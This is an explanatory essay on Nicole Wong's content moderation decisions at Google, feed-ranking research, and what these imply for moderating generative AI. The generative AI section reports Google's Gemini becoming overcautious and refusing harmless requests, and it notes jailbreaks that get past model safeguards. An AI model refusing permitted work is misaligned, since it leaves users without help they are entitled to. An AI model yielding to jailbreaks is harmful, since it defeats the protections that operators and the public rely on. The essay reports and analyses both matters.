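# Nicole Wong on content moderation and its lessons for generative AI

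## Nicole Wong's work at Google and Twitter

Nicole Wong is an American lawyer who, between 2004 and 2011, came to decide what stayed on Google's services. Wong later worked briefly at Twitter and then, in 2013 and 2014, in the White House as US deputy chief technology officer. The work at Google was an early and unusually personal form of content moderation, which means deciding which material a service removes, restricts, labels or leaves up, and carrying out those decisions. Content moderation is one part of trust and safety, the wider work of preventing harm on a service, from product design to enforcement and appeals. Many of Wong's hardest decisions concerned platforms, which are online services, such as YouTube and Twitter, that carry what their users post. Companies that build generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, now make comparable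 choices about what those systems will produce.

### From newspaper lawyer to "the Decider"

Wong wanted to be a journalist and applied only to law schools that offered a joint journalism degree. Wong's first clients were newspapers and broadcasters around San Francisco, who needed access to courtrooms and public records or a defence against libel suits. In a September 2018 podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, transcribed in Recode's *Full Q&A*, Wong recalled going to court because San Quentin prison was about to hold an execution without a reporter from the city's afternoon paper present.

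In the mid-1990s these clients started publishing online. From 1997 Wong also advised internet companies such as Yahoo, Netscape and Silicon Investor, a message board for penny-stock traders. Yahoo had just gone public and had two lawyers, neither with a background in publishing law. By Wong's account, most people at these companies thought of themselves as software developers and didn't see that running a message board gave them duties to its writers and readers.

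Google hired Wong as "senior compliance counsel" in 2004, when it had about 1,100 employees and search was its only real product. The title soon became "product counsel", on the theory that people don't invite compliance lawyers to meetings. Unlike an outside lawyer, who has no say in how a client designs a product, a product counsel works with the engineers while they design it and looks for a legal alternative if a plan would break the law. Data & Society, a research institute, credits Wong's colleague Alexander Macgillivray with creating the product counsel team; Wong helped it grow and became a deputy general counsel. When Google bought YouTube in October 2006, Wong took charge of that site's content policies as well.

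Wong's nickname, "the Decider", dates from these years. "It started as a joke in our department," she said on a podcast from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and they thought it was a tongue-in-cheek reference to President George W. Bush, whom people were also calling the Decider. Jeffrey Rosen, a law professor who wrote about Google's moderators for two magazines, gave WNYC Studios a similar account. He said Google's staff were struck that Wong was the one whose phone rang in the middle of the night when the Turkish government wanted a Greek football fan's video removed. *Content Moderation's Original 'Decider'* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021) says that Wong ran the decisions on what Google kept or removed when users or governments complained. One item critical of a political and religious organisation in India led to protests outside Google's Indian offices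 and threats of violence.

### What the law left open

Two pieces of US law shaped Wong's job, mostly by leaving it undefined. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging free speech but doesn't bind private companies, so if YouTube deletes a user's video, the user has no First Amendment claim against it. Wong has little patience with people who talk as if the amendment applied to companies: "These are all private parks that we're in, not public squares."

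Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a video can sue the uploader but generally not the platform. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so taking some posts down doesn't make a company liable for everything it leaves up. Exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims. Outside those exceptions, American law left YouTube free to keep or remove lawful videos.

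Even with that freedom, Google didn't leave everything up. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, argued on the same Knight First Amendment Institute podcast that a service applying only the First Amendment standard would quickly become unusable, because most spam is lawful commercial speech. Wong's reasons had more to do with the platform's audience and character. Google wanted as many people as possible to use YouTube, and it wrote community guidelines to tell them what they could come there for. In Wong's view, a company exercises its First Amendment rights when it chooses the tone of its own platform.

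Twitter, by contrast, told users that it would not actively monitor or censor their posts except in limited circumstances, and one of its executives called it "the free speech wing of the free speech party". Wong joined in about 2012, after a year and a half at home with their children, to build up the product counsel team under Macgillivray, by then Twitter's general counsel. The White House called about six months later. Wong's time at Twitter was short, and almost all the decisions Wong describes in public are from Google.

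The First Amendment influenced Google's decisions even though it didn't legally bind the company. Wong says that she and her colleagues leaned towards leaving material up because of their training in the First Amendment and the early internet belief that information should be free. Stamos says more broadly that the platforms' rules reflected American ideas about speech because American-trained lawyers wrote them.

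### The Saddam Hussein videos

YouTube generally left lawful material up unless it broke the site's guidelines, which restricted graphic violence. At the end of December 2006, soon after Iraq executed Saddam Hussein, users uploaded two videos, one with grainy footage of the hanging and the other showing his body in the morgue. Both broke the guidelines in force at the time, so a reviewer relying only on the text would have removed both.

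Wong's team kept the video of the hanging because "from a historical perspective it had real value", and took down the morgue footage as gratuitous violence. The ban came from the guidelines, but nothing in their wording led to an exception for historical value. The team made that exception and judged that only the hanging video qualified. Wong's line is defensible, but someone could reasonably have argued the reverse, because the hanging video shows a man being killed, while the morgue footage shows only that he is dead, which was also news.

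In 2007, YouTube removed a video of four men brutally beating another man in a cell, again as gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters then explained that Wael Abbas, an Egyptian human rights activist, had posted it to show the world what the police were doing. Wong and the team restored it. This time the team hadn't known who posted the video or why, and nobody could have learned that by watching it more carefully.

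The question came up again in June 2009, with a video of a protester in Iran who was shot in the chest and died on camera. YouTube kept the video up for its political significance, and this time changed its policies and internal guidelines on violence to allow for it. A judgement that one team had made about a dictator's execution was becoming a rule that reviewers who had never met Wong could apply.

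### Rules that travel

Wong told the Knight First Amendment Institute podcast that reviewers with very different backgrounds, spread over several continents, had to be able to understand and apply the rules. Wong therefore borrowed the idea of precedent from law, which meant deciding a case, recording the reason, and treating the next similar case the same way. One argument for this is fairness to users. Another is that one person doesn't have to decide every case, a job Wong didn't want "at two o'clock in the morning for every small piece of content".

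Relying on precedent makes decisions somewhat less accurate, and the loss grows with volume. When staff passed a hard case up to Wong, Wong could spend a day on it and ask colleagues in India what the material meant there before ruling. By 2018 Wong had heard that reviewers at the big platforms had four or five seconds for a controversial item. A rule that has to be applied in five seconds can't include much of what Wong learned in a day. Stamos said that inside a large company, lawyers would draft a fine distinction, and the operations staff would test it on perhaps 10,000 posts and report that a fifth of the removals were wrong and the rule had to be simpler.

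Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their decisions. Wong told Recode about *The Cleaners*, a documentary on contract moderators in the Philippines who tried hard to follow the rules but were still influenced by their Catholic upbringing. When an American posts something, a person in Turkey sees it and a Filipino contractor judges it, it isn't obvious whose standards should apply. Wong sympathised with Facebook's attempt to apply one set of rules worldwide, as the only way to work at that size, but doubted that it could capture what a post means in each place. Wong also acknowledged having probably made "inconsistent, bad decisions" at Google, where precedent had made decisions more consistent but not reliably right.

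### Thailand, Turkey and the limits of one standard

Governments posed the greatest challenge to a single standard. In November 2006 Thailand announced that it would block YouTube unless Google removed twenty videos. Some plainly broke YouTube's terms, while others showed doctored pictures of the king with feet on his head. Wong's first reaction was that this was "a stupid Photoshop", but insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

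Then Wong went to Thailand. Wong estimated that 85 per cent of people there wore yellow, the king's colour, to work on Mondays, and some of the people Wong met had tears in their eyes when they spoke of the insults. Wong came away asking what entitled "a U.S. attorney sitting in California" to tell them to live with it. Google deferred to local law on the monarchy and agreed to hide the videos from viewers in Thailand, while leaving them up everywhere else. But it kept videos that criticised the Thai military visible even in Thailand, treating political criticism differently from insults to the monarchy, a distinction that Thai law had not made.

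The same compromise eventually failed in Turkey. In March 2007 a Turkish court ordered a block on YouTube over a parody news broadcast that joked that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, was gay. The video was already gone, but Turkey sent a list of dozens more. Wong and colleagues studied the Turkish law on insulting Atatürk, compared each video with it, and offered to hide the ones that broke it from viewers in Turkey. This worked for a while, but Turkey then demanded that Google remove such videos worldwide. Google refused because agreeing would have applied Turkey's insult law to viewers in other countries, and Turkey blocked the whole site. By early 2010 the block had lasted two years.

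In *Testimony of Nicole Wong* (2008), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee on human rights, Wong described Google's general policy of removing illegal material narrowly, and only for the country that banned it. Government blocks were often less precise. When Indonesia's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube over "Fitna", a short film attacking Islam, the block also hid dozens of videos in which Indonesians criticised the film. A Pakistani provider made a mistake in carrying out a similar order and took YouTube offline around the world for several hours.

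The statement was a company's case to legislators, and the policy looks weakest in China, where Wong had to defend it hardest. Google had run a filtered search engine there since 2006. Wong told the senators that it showed users a notice whenever it withheld results, that Chinese competitors had copied the practice, and that on balance the decision was right. A notice tells people that something is missing, but they still can't read it. The law also suppressed political dissent, a very different purpose from protecting a much-loved king. In early 2010, after an attack on its systems, Google found that outsiders had accessed the email accounts of human rights advocates, and it said that it was no longer comfortable censoring its results in China.

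### Two generations of internet countries

Wong attributes these disputes to a change in who was online. The first generation of internet countries was the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and Japan. They had similar ideas about the rule of law, free expression and privacy, and their internet users were disproportionately white, male and educated, so disputes stayed within a narrow range. A second generation, including China, India, Russia, Brazil, Thailand, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, then came online in large numbers, with different laws and expectations about what people may say. Wong has dated the shift to about 2005 in one account and about 2007 in another. American companies were slow to notice it. Wong says that early on, a small start-up was typically baffled by a foreign legal demand and wondered why it was getting a letter from, for example, Chile, when it had never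 intended to be there.

The division is useful but rough, because the first generation already disagreed about speech. Wong's Senate statement cites Germany's ban on Nazi propaganda and Canada's law on hatred against protected groups, both of which Google obeyed on its local search sites. It also lists Spain among the countries where users had reported blocks on Blogger, Google's blogging service. After 2005, disagreements more often ended with a government cutting off the whole service.

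In May 2008 Wong counted at least eleven countries that had blocked YouTube since the previous year. By 2009 the count across Google's services was twenty-five. In an essay for the Knight Foundation, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, Wong called this "a catastrophe" and said it had felt like one because people in the industry believed that a government block was the worst thing that could happen to a platform and the people relying on it.

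Wong no longer believes that. They wrote that being blocked may be less bad than being "turned into a weapon against our users and against our own government". Part of the reason is [how companies designed their products], but Myanmar is the starkest example of the reversal.

In 2008, Myanmar was one of Wong's best examples of what an open platform could do. Its military government had expelled foreign journalists and shut down the national media while it crushed protests led by Buddhist monks in 2007, and people inside the country used YouTube and Blogger to publish evidence of the crackdown. A decade later, UN investigators and human rights groups accused Facebook of facilitating violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, by letting hate speech and false news about them spread. Facebook was not blocked in Myanmar, and people's access to it contributed to the harm.

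Evelyn Douek, the legal scholar who hosts the Knight First Amendment Institute podcast, blames the failure on companies entering new markets without building the means to moderate there. Wong's public remarks on the Rohingya are brief. Wong told Recode that on this subject a person has to look at the material and "make the moral call". But Wong's account of how they worked at Google supports Douek's criticism. The extra day on a hard Indian case was useful because there were people in India to ask, and the trip to Thailand changed a decision that had looked obvious from California. A company with millions of users in a country but no one there who speaks the language can't learn from local people in either way, however good its written rules are.

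## Product design as a cause of misinformation and abuse

Wong puts more weight on the goals a company chooses when it first designs a product than on local staffing or moderation rules, though improving both might have limited the harm in Myanmar. Wong calls these goals the "pillars" of a design. Moderators can only deal with what the resulting product shows people, and Wong says the pillars changed for the worse in the mid-2000s.

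### From relevance to engagement

When Wong joined Google in 2004, the pillars of web search were comprehensiveness, relevance and speed. Comprehensiveness meant covering as much of the web as possible, and relevance meant answering the user's question and ranking the results by importance and accuracy. Speed mattered because Google had found that it measurably affected whether people used the service or went elsewhere.

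Social networks then emerged, along with behavioural advertising, which targets people using a record of what they do online. Companies now wanted to know as much as they could about each user and the user's friends, and the pillars of product design became personalization, engagement and speed. Wong describes personalization as fitting content to what the company already knows about someone, and engagement as keeping people on the service and measuring success and profit by how long they stay.

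Wong told Recode that personalization is not the same as relevance. Someone who asks a search engine whether a vaccine is safe wants an answer, and can leave once they have it. A social media feed has no question to answer, so the company uses its record of which posts kept this person reading to pick similar ones. If an alarming story about vaccines held their attention yesterday, another one is a good choice today by the company's measure, whether or not it's true.

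Wong said that "the most outrageous thing you can find" is what keeps people on a service. A ranking system that rewards attention can promote outrage even if nobody at the company wants it to, because outrage attracts attention. Speed also has a different effect in a feed than in a search engine, because a false or abusive post can reach many people before anyone has checked it.

### Why removing more posts isn't enough

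Wong thinks that taking down more content, writing more rules and being more open about complaints are all good practices, but writes that none of them "fundamentally change the product that is operating as designed". When a moderator removes a post, the ranking system replaces it with whichever remaining post it predicts will do best. The decision on the Saddam Hussein videos determined what people could find on YouTube, but it did not affect what sort of video the site would promote next.

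Abusive users also adapt to the rules. Wong says that trolls have read the terms of service and go right up to the limit of what is allowed, so a moderator who applies the rules correctly will leave much of their material up. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that filtering has limited reach. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering offensive content changed how visible it was but not how users behaved. Seeing less abuse is still a benefit, so this is a reason to do more than filter, not to stop filtering.

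### Speech that silences and platforms as weapons

Harassment is one reason Wong's view of free expression has changed since the Google years. Wong credits the legal scholar Danielle Citron with the point that harassment can itself suppress speech by silencing its targets. In the Knight Foundation essay, Wong describes bad actors who bully, threaten and take up so much room that they "push other users off the service". Leaving an abusive post up can therefore suppress speech too, and a count of removals doesn't capture that loss. A platform that removed nothing could still lose speakers, including the vulnerable people Wong had hoped the internet would help.

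The other reason is that open platforms proved useful to people attacking democratic institutions. Wong admits she did not foresee the scale of this. For a while, companies could keep bad actors in check, but then state agents and self-described insurrectionists adopted trolls' techniques to undermine people's trust in institutions, in one another and in known facts. Users can see when a government blocks YouTube, but they may never find out that it deceived them through a covert campaign on the site.

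Neither change led Wong to advocate heavy censorship. In 2018 Wong warned that authoritarian governments used some of the popular remedies, such as admitting only verified users or banning whole types of content, and that China, Russia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia would demand whatever the companies built for the United States. This makes product redesign attractive, since it might reduce abuse without giving anyone more power to delete speech.

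### The slow food proposal

Wong suggests a "slow food movement for the Internet", named after the movement that began in Italy in the 1980s. Companies would design their products around accuracy, authenticity and context instead of personalization, engagement and speed.

Wong offered this as a personal idea and hasn't worked it out in detail. Presumably accuracy would favour claims that hold up, authenticity would favour accounts and recordings that are what they appear to be, and context would give readers enough background to understand what they're seeing. The hard part is measurement. A company can easily record how long someone watched a video, and it has no equally cheap signal for whether the video is true. Wong's own examples of change are much more modest. Twitter added warning labels and some friction, meaning a deliberate extra step, before people could retweet. Facebook and Instagram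 experimented with hiding the number of likes. Wong thought it unclear whether these features improved behaviour, and doubted that they would survive the pressure for advertising revenue. (They also mention publicly funded online spaces as another route.)

Wong herself raised the main objection to the new pillars. Under them, Black Lives Matter or the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square might have had "a little bit more trouble getting off the ground quickly", and news of the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, might have spread more slowly. Wong thought these drawbacks might be worth accepting.

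Slowing the feed may sacrifice more than "a little". Wael Abbas's video of Egyptian police beating a prisoner is the kind of material that a slower system would hold back, since YouTube's staff didn't at first know what it showed. A feed that waits for confirmation favours people whom others can already vouch for, such as officials and large news organisations. Someone filming the police on a phone usually has nobody to vouch for them in the first hour, when it matters most. Whether slowing the feed is worth this loss depends on how much harm the fast feed does.

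### What technology didn't create

Wong argues that social media companies didn't create misogyny, racism, anti-Semitism or distrust of government, and can't fix them. Much of the decline in Americans' trust in government happened before social media existed. Wong cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share who trust their government always or most of the time fell from a peak of 77 per cent in 1964 to 24 per cent when Wong was writing.

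Wong told Recode that neither technology nor Russian disinformation explained the result of the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump had been open about his views, Wong said, and 63 million people voted for him anyway. Wong agreed when Swisher replied that a few thousand votes in a few states might have changed the outcome, and that Facebook could have helped shift them.

The claim is that product design amplifies existing hostility and falsehood. If that's right, a better feed should make people somewhat less hostile but leave most of the problem unsolved.

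### What engagement ranking selects

There is good evidence from Twitter that ranking by engagement favours inflammatory posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 for their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. The chronological tweets served as a control, because an angry feed might simply reflect a user's taste for angry people.

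The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets spread around their average), and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17.

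Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. Wong's distinction between what holds people's attention and what serves them therefore seems right, at least for politics.

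The same researchers tried sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The result is tentative because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to sort, but it suggests that giving people what they ask for won't by itself give them context.

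*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore promote outrage partly by favouring political posts in general, which is a weaker mechanism than the one Wong describes.

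### Whether the feed changes its readers

Showing that a feed contains more hostility is easier than showing that it makes people more hostile. In the best-known test of a feed's effects on people, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Their results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes over up to three months.

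A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested personalization by cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. None of the eight attitudes measured changed detectably, including affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters) and belief in false claims. This result fits Wong's account worst, because she objects to personalization for narrowing people's world, and moderately widening it had no measurable effect on these attitudes.

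Neither experiment can detect whether a ranking system changes what people write, though, because if Meta changes the feed for a few thousand people, everyone else goes on writing posts for the old system. As Milli and colleagues point out, a design that rewards anger may also lead people to express more of it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is another reason for caution about the null results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage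 points less likely to think well of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving that feed. An experiment that only switches ranking off, as the one with Meta did, would then find little effect even if ranking had mattered a great deal earlier. The comparison is imperfect because only about a quarter of the users started on the chronological feed, and they may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

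This supports Wong's view that ranking is powerful more than it supports her account of what ranking does. Neither switch changed affective polarization, so X's feed seems to have persuaded people in one political direction without making the two sides dislike each other more. The feed's content looks closer to Wong's description. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy as a design goal.

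Piccardi and colleagues ran the most direct test of hostility, a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election. They left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. After that, a browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. One group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, another had extra ones inserted at random points, and each had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

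Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people scrolled, but the difference was gone by the follow-up survey. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller.

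### Feeds with different goals

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing Wong's new pillars. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension to reorder the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people, comparing five alternative ranking methods with the platforms' own. One method moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, which made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

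Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. They reduced the researchers' combined index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the two alternatives just described reduced it most, by 0.042 and 0.044. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence or on wellbeing. Even the feed with added news didn't make people better informed, which is disappointing if we hope that accuracy as a pillar will produce accurate beliefs.

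The companies lost little engagement, if any. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in the time people spent on X. Wong doubted that healthier designs could survive the pressure for engagement, but these figures suggest that the two may conflict less than she feared. However, users were a little less happy with the altered feeds, and the feed with added news was among those they liked least.

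These effects are small, as Wong's limit on the argument would suggest. They may understate what a company could achieve, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted.

None of the five alternatives made anyone wait before posting, so the experiment provides little evidence about Wong's worry over protest movements. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, provides some indirect evidence. It found that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but spreads it more evenly among the accounts that people already follow, while a ranked feed concentrates it on accounts that similar users favour. That concentration helps outrageous posts spread, and it presumably helped videos from Ferguson spread too.

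### Meta's 2025 rollback

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, citing alleged bias. The company said it might have suppressed posts that many users would consider acceptable political commentary, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Early that year, Wong thought the end of fact-checking mattered less than Meta's changes to ranking and to the personalization of political content.

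That follows from the argument about pillars. A fact-checker deals with one claim at a time, usually after it has started to spread, while a change in ranking affects nearly everything that every user sees. The announcement covered both fact-checking and ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists it as both a policy change and a worldwide change to the feed algorithm. The study's main finding is that algorithm changes made news less visible on Facebook in the years before the rollback. Ranking decisions can clearly alter what people see there, which is the better-supported half of Wong's reading.

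The effect on what people believe is much less certain. The null results from Facebook in 2020 are a reason to doubt that it will be large, although those experiments tested different changes. Stray and colleagues were running an experiment on Facebook when Meta made its announcement, but they sent their last survey within two weeks of it, too early to detect much. Outside researchers can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, but they can't restore Meta's 2024 ranking system, so they would need Meta's help to run a controlled comparison of the old and new feeds.

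## Which moderation lessons apply to generative AI

Wong's account of feeds is about companies that choose among posts other people wrote. A chatbot or image generator makes the material itself, and Wong has said very little in public about that. The Albright Institute's *Nicole Wong*, a Wellesley College profile, lists AI governance among the subjects on which Wong advises companies. Wong also discussed innovation on stage there with the journalist Bina Venkataraman, but the Albright Institute's *2025 Wintersession Highlights* (2025) doesn't report Wong's views on AI. Wong chairs the board of the Mozilla Foundation, whose parent project wants open and decentralised AI, but the published statements on that subject come from its president, Mark Surman.

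Magid (2026) reported in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* that nearly 1,400 trust and safety professionals met in San Francisco in July 2026, and that many now work on making AI platforms safer. A former TikTok safety specialist argues in Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash* that many of the new problems AI raises closely parallel ones the field spent two decades learning to handle. Some do, but a few of Wong's best-known decisions depended on facts about posts that aren't true of generated output.

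### Wong on AI as a moderator

Wong did talk about AI as a tool for judging posts. As an outside lawyer, Wong reviewed suspected child abuse images that a company had printed and put in a manila envelope, and decided whether the company had to take each one down and report it. On the Knight First Amendment Institute podcast, Wong called the tools that have replaced this method a huge step forward.

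Wong was much less happy to hear executives promise that better AI would deal with terrorist content or pornography. Wong wanted people to be "really skeptical" about whether AI could do this and whether anyone should want it to, and did not want to "delegate those kind of moral choices to a machine".

These two views are compatible. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it and whatever the caption says, so moderators can mostly rely on software that recognises known images. But Wong's team had to decide how much the historical value of the video of Saddam Hussein's hanging mattered.

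The podcast episode mentions Twitter's suspension of several journalists in December 2022, so it came out just as ChatGPT was reaching the public. Wong and Alex Stamos mostly had in mind an older kind of AI, which learns to sort posts by copying thousands of past decisions. Stamos compared it to "an army of five-year-olds", who could quickly sort a mountain of sweets by colour but couldn't build the Taj Mahal. He said a sensible system would act alone on a post it rates as 99 per cent likely to be hate speech, let the post through at 1 per cent, and call in a person at around 50 per cent.

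### The case for letting models do more

Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety at Twitter for more than a decade, favours using AI for scale, with humans checking its work. Twitter carried about 500 million tweets a day in 2014, when Harvey pointed out in a TED talk that a one-in-a-million event happened there 500 times a day. No team could have spent a day thinking about each one, as Wong sometimes did with a single case at Google.

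Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, goes further. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), he and Samidh Chakrabarti argue that a large language model can read a written policy and apply it directly. Older software had to infer the policy from examples, so a company that changed a rule needed thousands of newly labelled posts to retrain the software. With a language model, staff edit the text of the rule, and the next decision follows the new version.

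OpenAI described one way of doing this in *Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* (2023). Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. The model labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels, rewrite the ambiguous parts of the rule, and repeat the process. OpenAI said this could cut months of policy work to hours. In its own tests, GPT-4 labelled posts about as well as lightly trained moderators, but experienced ones did better. Models have improved enormously since then, so current ones can probably do at least as well as GPT-4 did.

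This weakens the first half of Wong's objection, about whether AI can do the job. A language model can use more context than a reviewer with five seconds per post and can apply finer distinctions than the operations staff Stamos described would have accepted. It could plausibly have detected that the caption on Wael Abbas's video was in Arabic and mentioned the police.

The second half of the objection, about whether we want machines to make these choices, doesn't depend on accuracy. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), ran more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups of people through seven AI moderation systems. The systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hate speech, so a company that picks one is also picking a view of hate speech, perhaps without having discussed it. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation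 Rights Risks* (2025), a summary of a panel of human rights and industry groups, raises a related worry, that a handful of companies build the models that many smaller services use. If those services all rely on the same model, they will all be affected by its mistakes.

Harvey's answer is to have humans check the work, which only helps if they have time to disagree. A reviewer with thirty seconds to check a confident verdict will probably approve it. It is better to have people write the rules, decide the new and difficult cases, and check a sample of the easy ones for errors, as Wong's own practice suggests.

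### Posts and generated answers

YouTube decides whether to carry videos that people have already made. A chatbot produces its answer only after the user asks, so the company running it has more places to step in. It can screen requests before they reach the model. The model may refuse or give part of an answer. A second system can check the answer before or while the user reads it, and the company can suspend people who keep asking for forbidden things.

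Willner claims that a chatbot company can do everything a platform can, by checking inputs and outputs, and can also train the model itself. In training, people or other models score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Platforms have no equivalent, since YouTube can't train its users not to want to upload videos of beatings. Wong's complaint that removing posts leaves the product unchanged doesn't apply to training, because training changes the product.

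Training is also hard to target precisely. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google had to stop Gemini from generating any pictures of people while it worked on a fix, whereas Wong's team corrected its mistake about the Abbas video by restoring that one video.

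Willner's claim also holds only while the company runs the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy without the input and output checks and retrain it to refuse less. And the owner of an image generator can't take down a fake photograph once a user has copied it from the generator to Facebook.

The generative AI counterparts of Wong's trolls are people who write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. Stamos said that anyone who makes a trust and safety decision finds out the next day how intelligent adversaries will react. The UK AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), said it had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose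 from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. As with platforms, the defences can make abuse much harder without ending it.

The main difference is that the company's own system produces the words. Wong could leave a hateful but lawful video on YouTube and say, reasonably, that the uploader was the one speaking. A company whose chatbot writes the same speech has a much weaker excuse, even if a user asked for it. (Section 230 protects services from liability for what other people provide, so it may not cover a chatbot's answers at all.)

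It also undermines some of Wong's reasons for leaving things up. YouTube kept the hanging video and restored Abbas's because they recorded real events. A generated video of a police beating isn't evidence that anything happened. Artists and teachers may still have good reasons to want one, but the argument that made YouTube's exceptions to its violence rules so persuasive doesn't apply to it.

However, a refusal usually restricts a user less than a removal does. In the Knight Foundation essay, Wong criticised proposals that would make platforms screen everything before it appeared, which chatbots do routinely. But someone whose chatbot won't draft a pamphlet can still write and publish it. Refusals are more worrying when the request is for information, such as what happened at a massacre that a government denies, and when most people in a country rely on the same two or three chatbots.

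Wong's experience with governments applies to generative AI almost unchanged. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it turn photographs of real women into sexualised images. X, which carries Grok, then said it would stop people from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal. Google reached the same compromise in Thailand, but for viewing rather than generating material. The compromise looks worse for Grok, because the women in these pictures are harmed wherever the person requesting them lives, whereas Google was deferring to Thai feeling about a king whose critics had a point to make.

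### Rules, refusals and appeals

When YouTube removed the Abbas video, outsiders noticed and objected. But only the user sees a wrong refusal in a private chat, and the user may not know whether it came from a rule, a faulty filter or a quirk of the model. Published rules and a working appeals process are therefore more important for chatbots than they were for YouTube.

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at how well companies provide them. They analysed the moderation policies of 14 public web-based generative AI tools, then studied Reddit discussions in which people described what happened when these tools blocked something or failed to.

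The policies were broad but usually lacked detail on how the companies put them into practice. They were also vague about how users could report problems or appeal. According to the Reddit discussions, the tools blocked many malicious requests, but users were often frustrated by bad moderation decisions and the poor support they got afterwards.

People who post on Reddit about a refusal are more likely to be annoyed than the average user, so the study can't be used to estimate how often these tools refuse wrongly. The finding about policies is firmer, since anyone can read them. There was a similar gap at Google, where the written guidelines on violence lagged behind the exceptions Wong's team was making. But her team could set a precedent, whereas when a model refuses, nobody at the company has necessarily made a decision that could be recorded or appealed.

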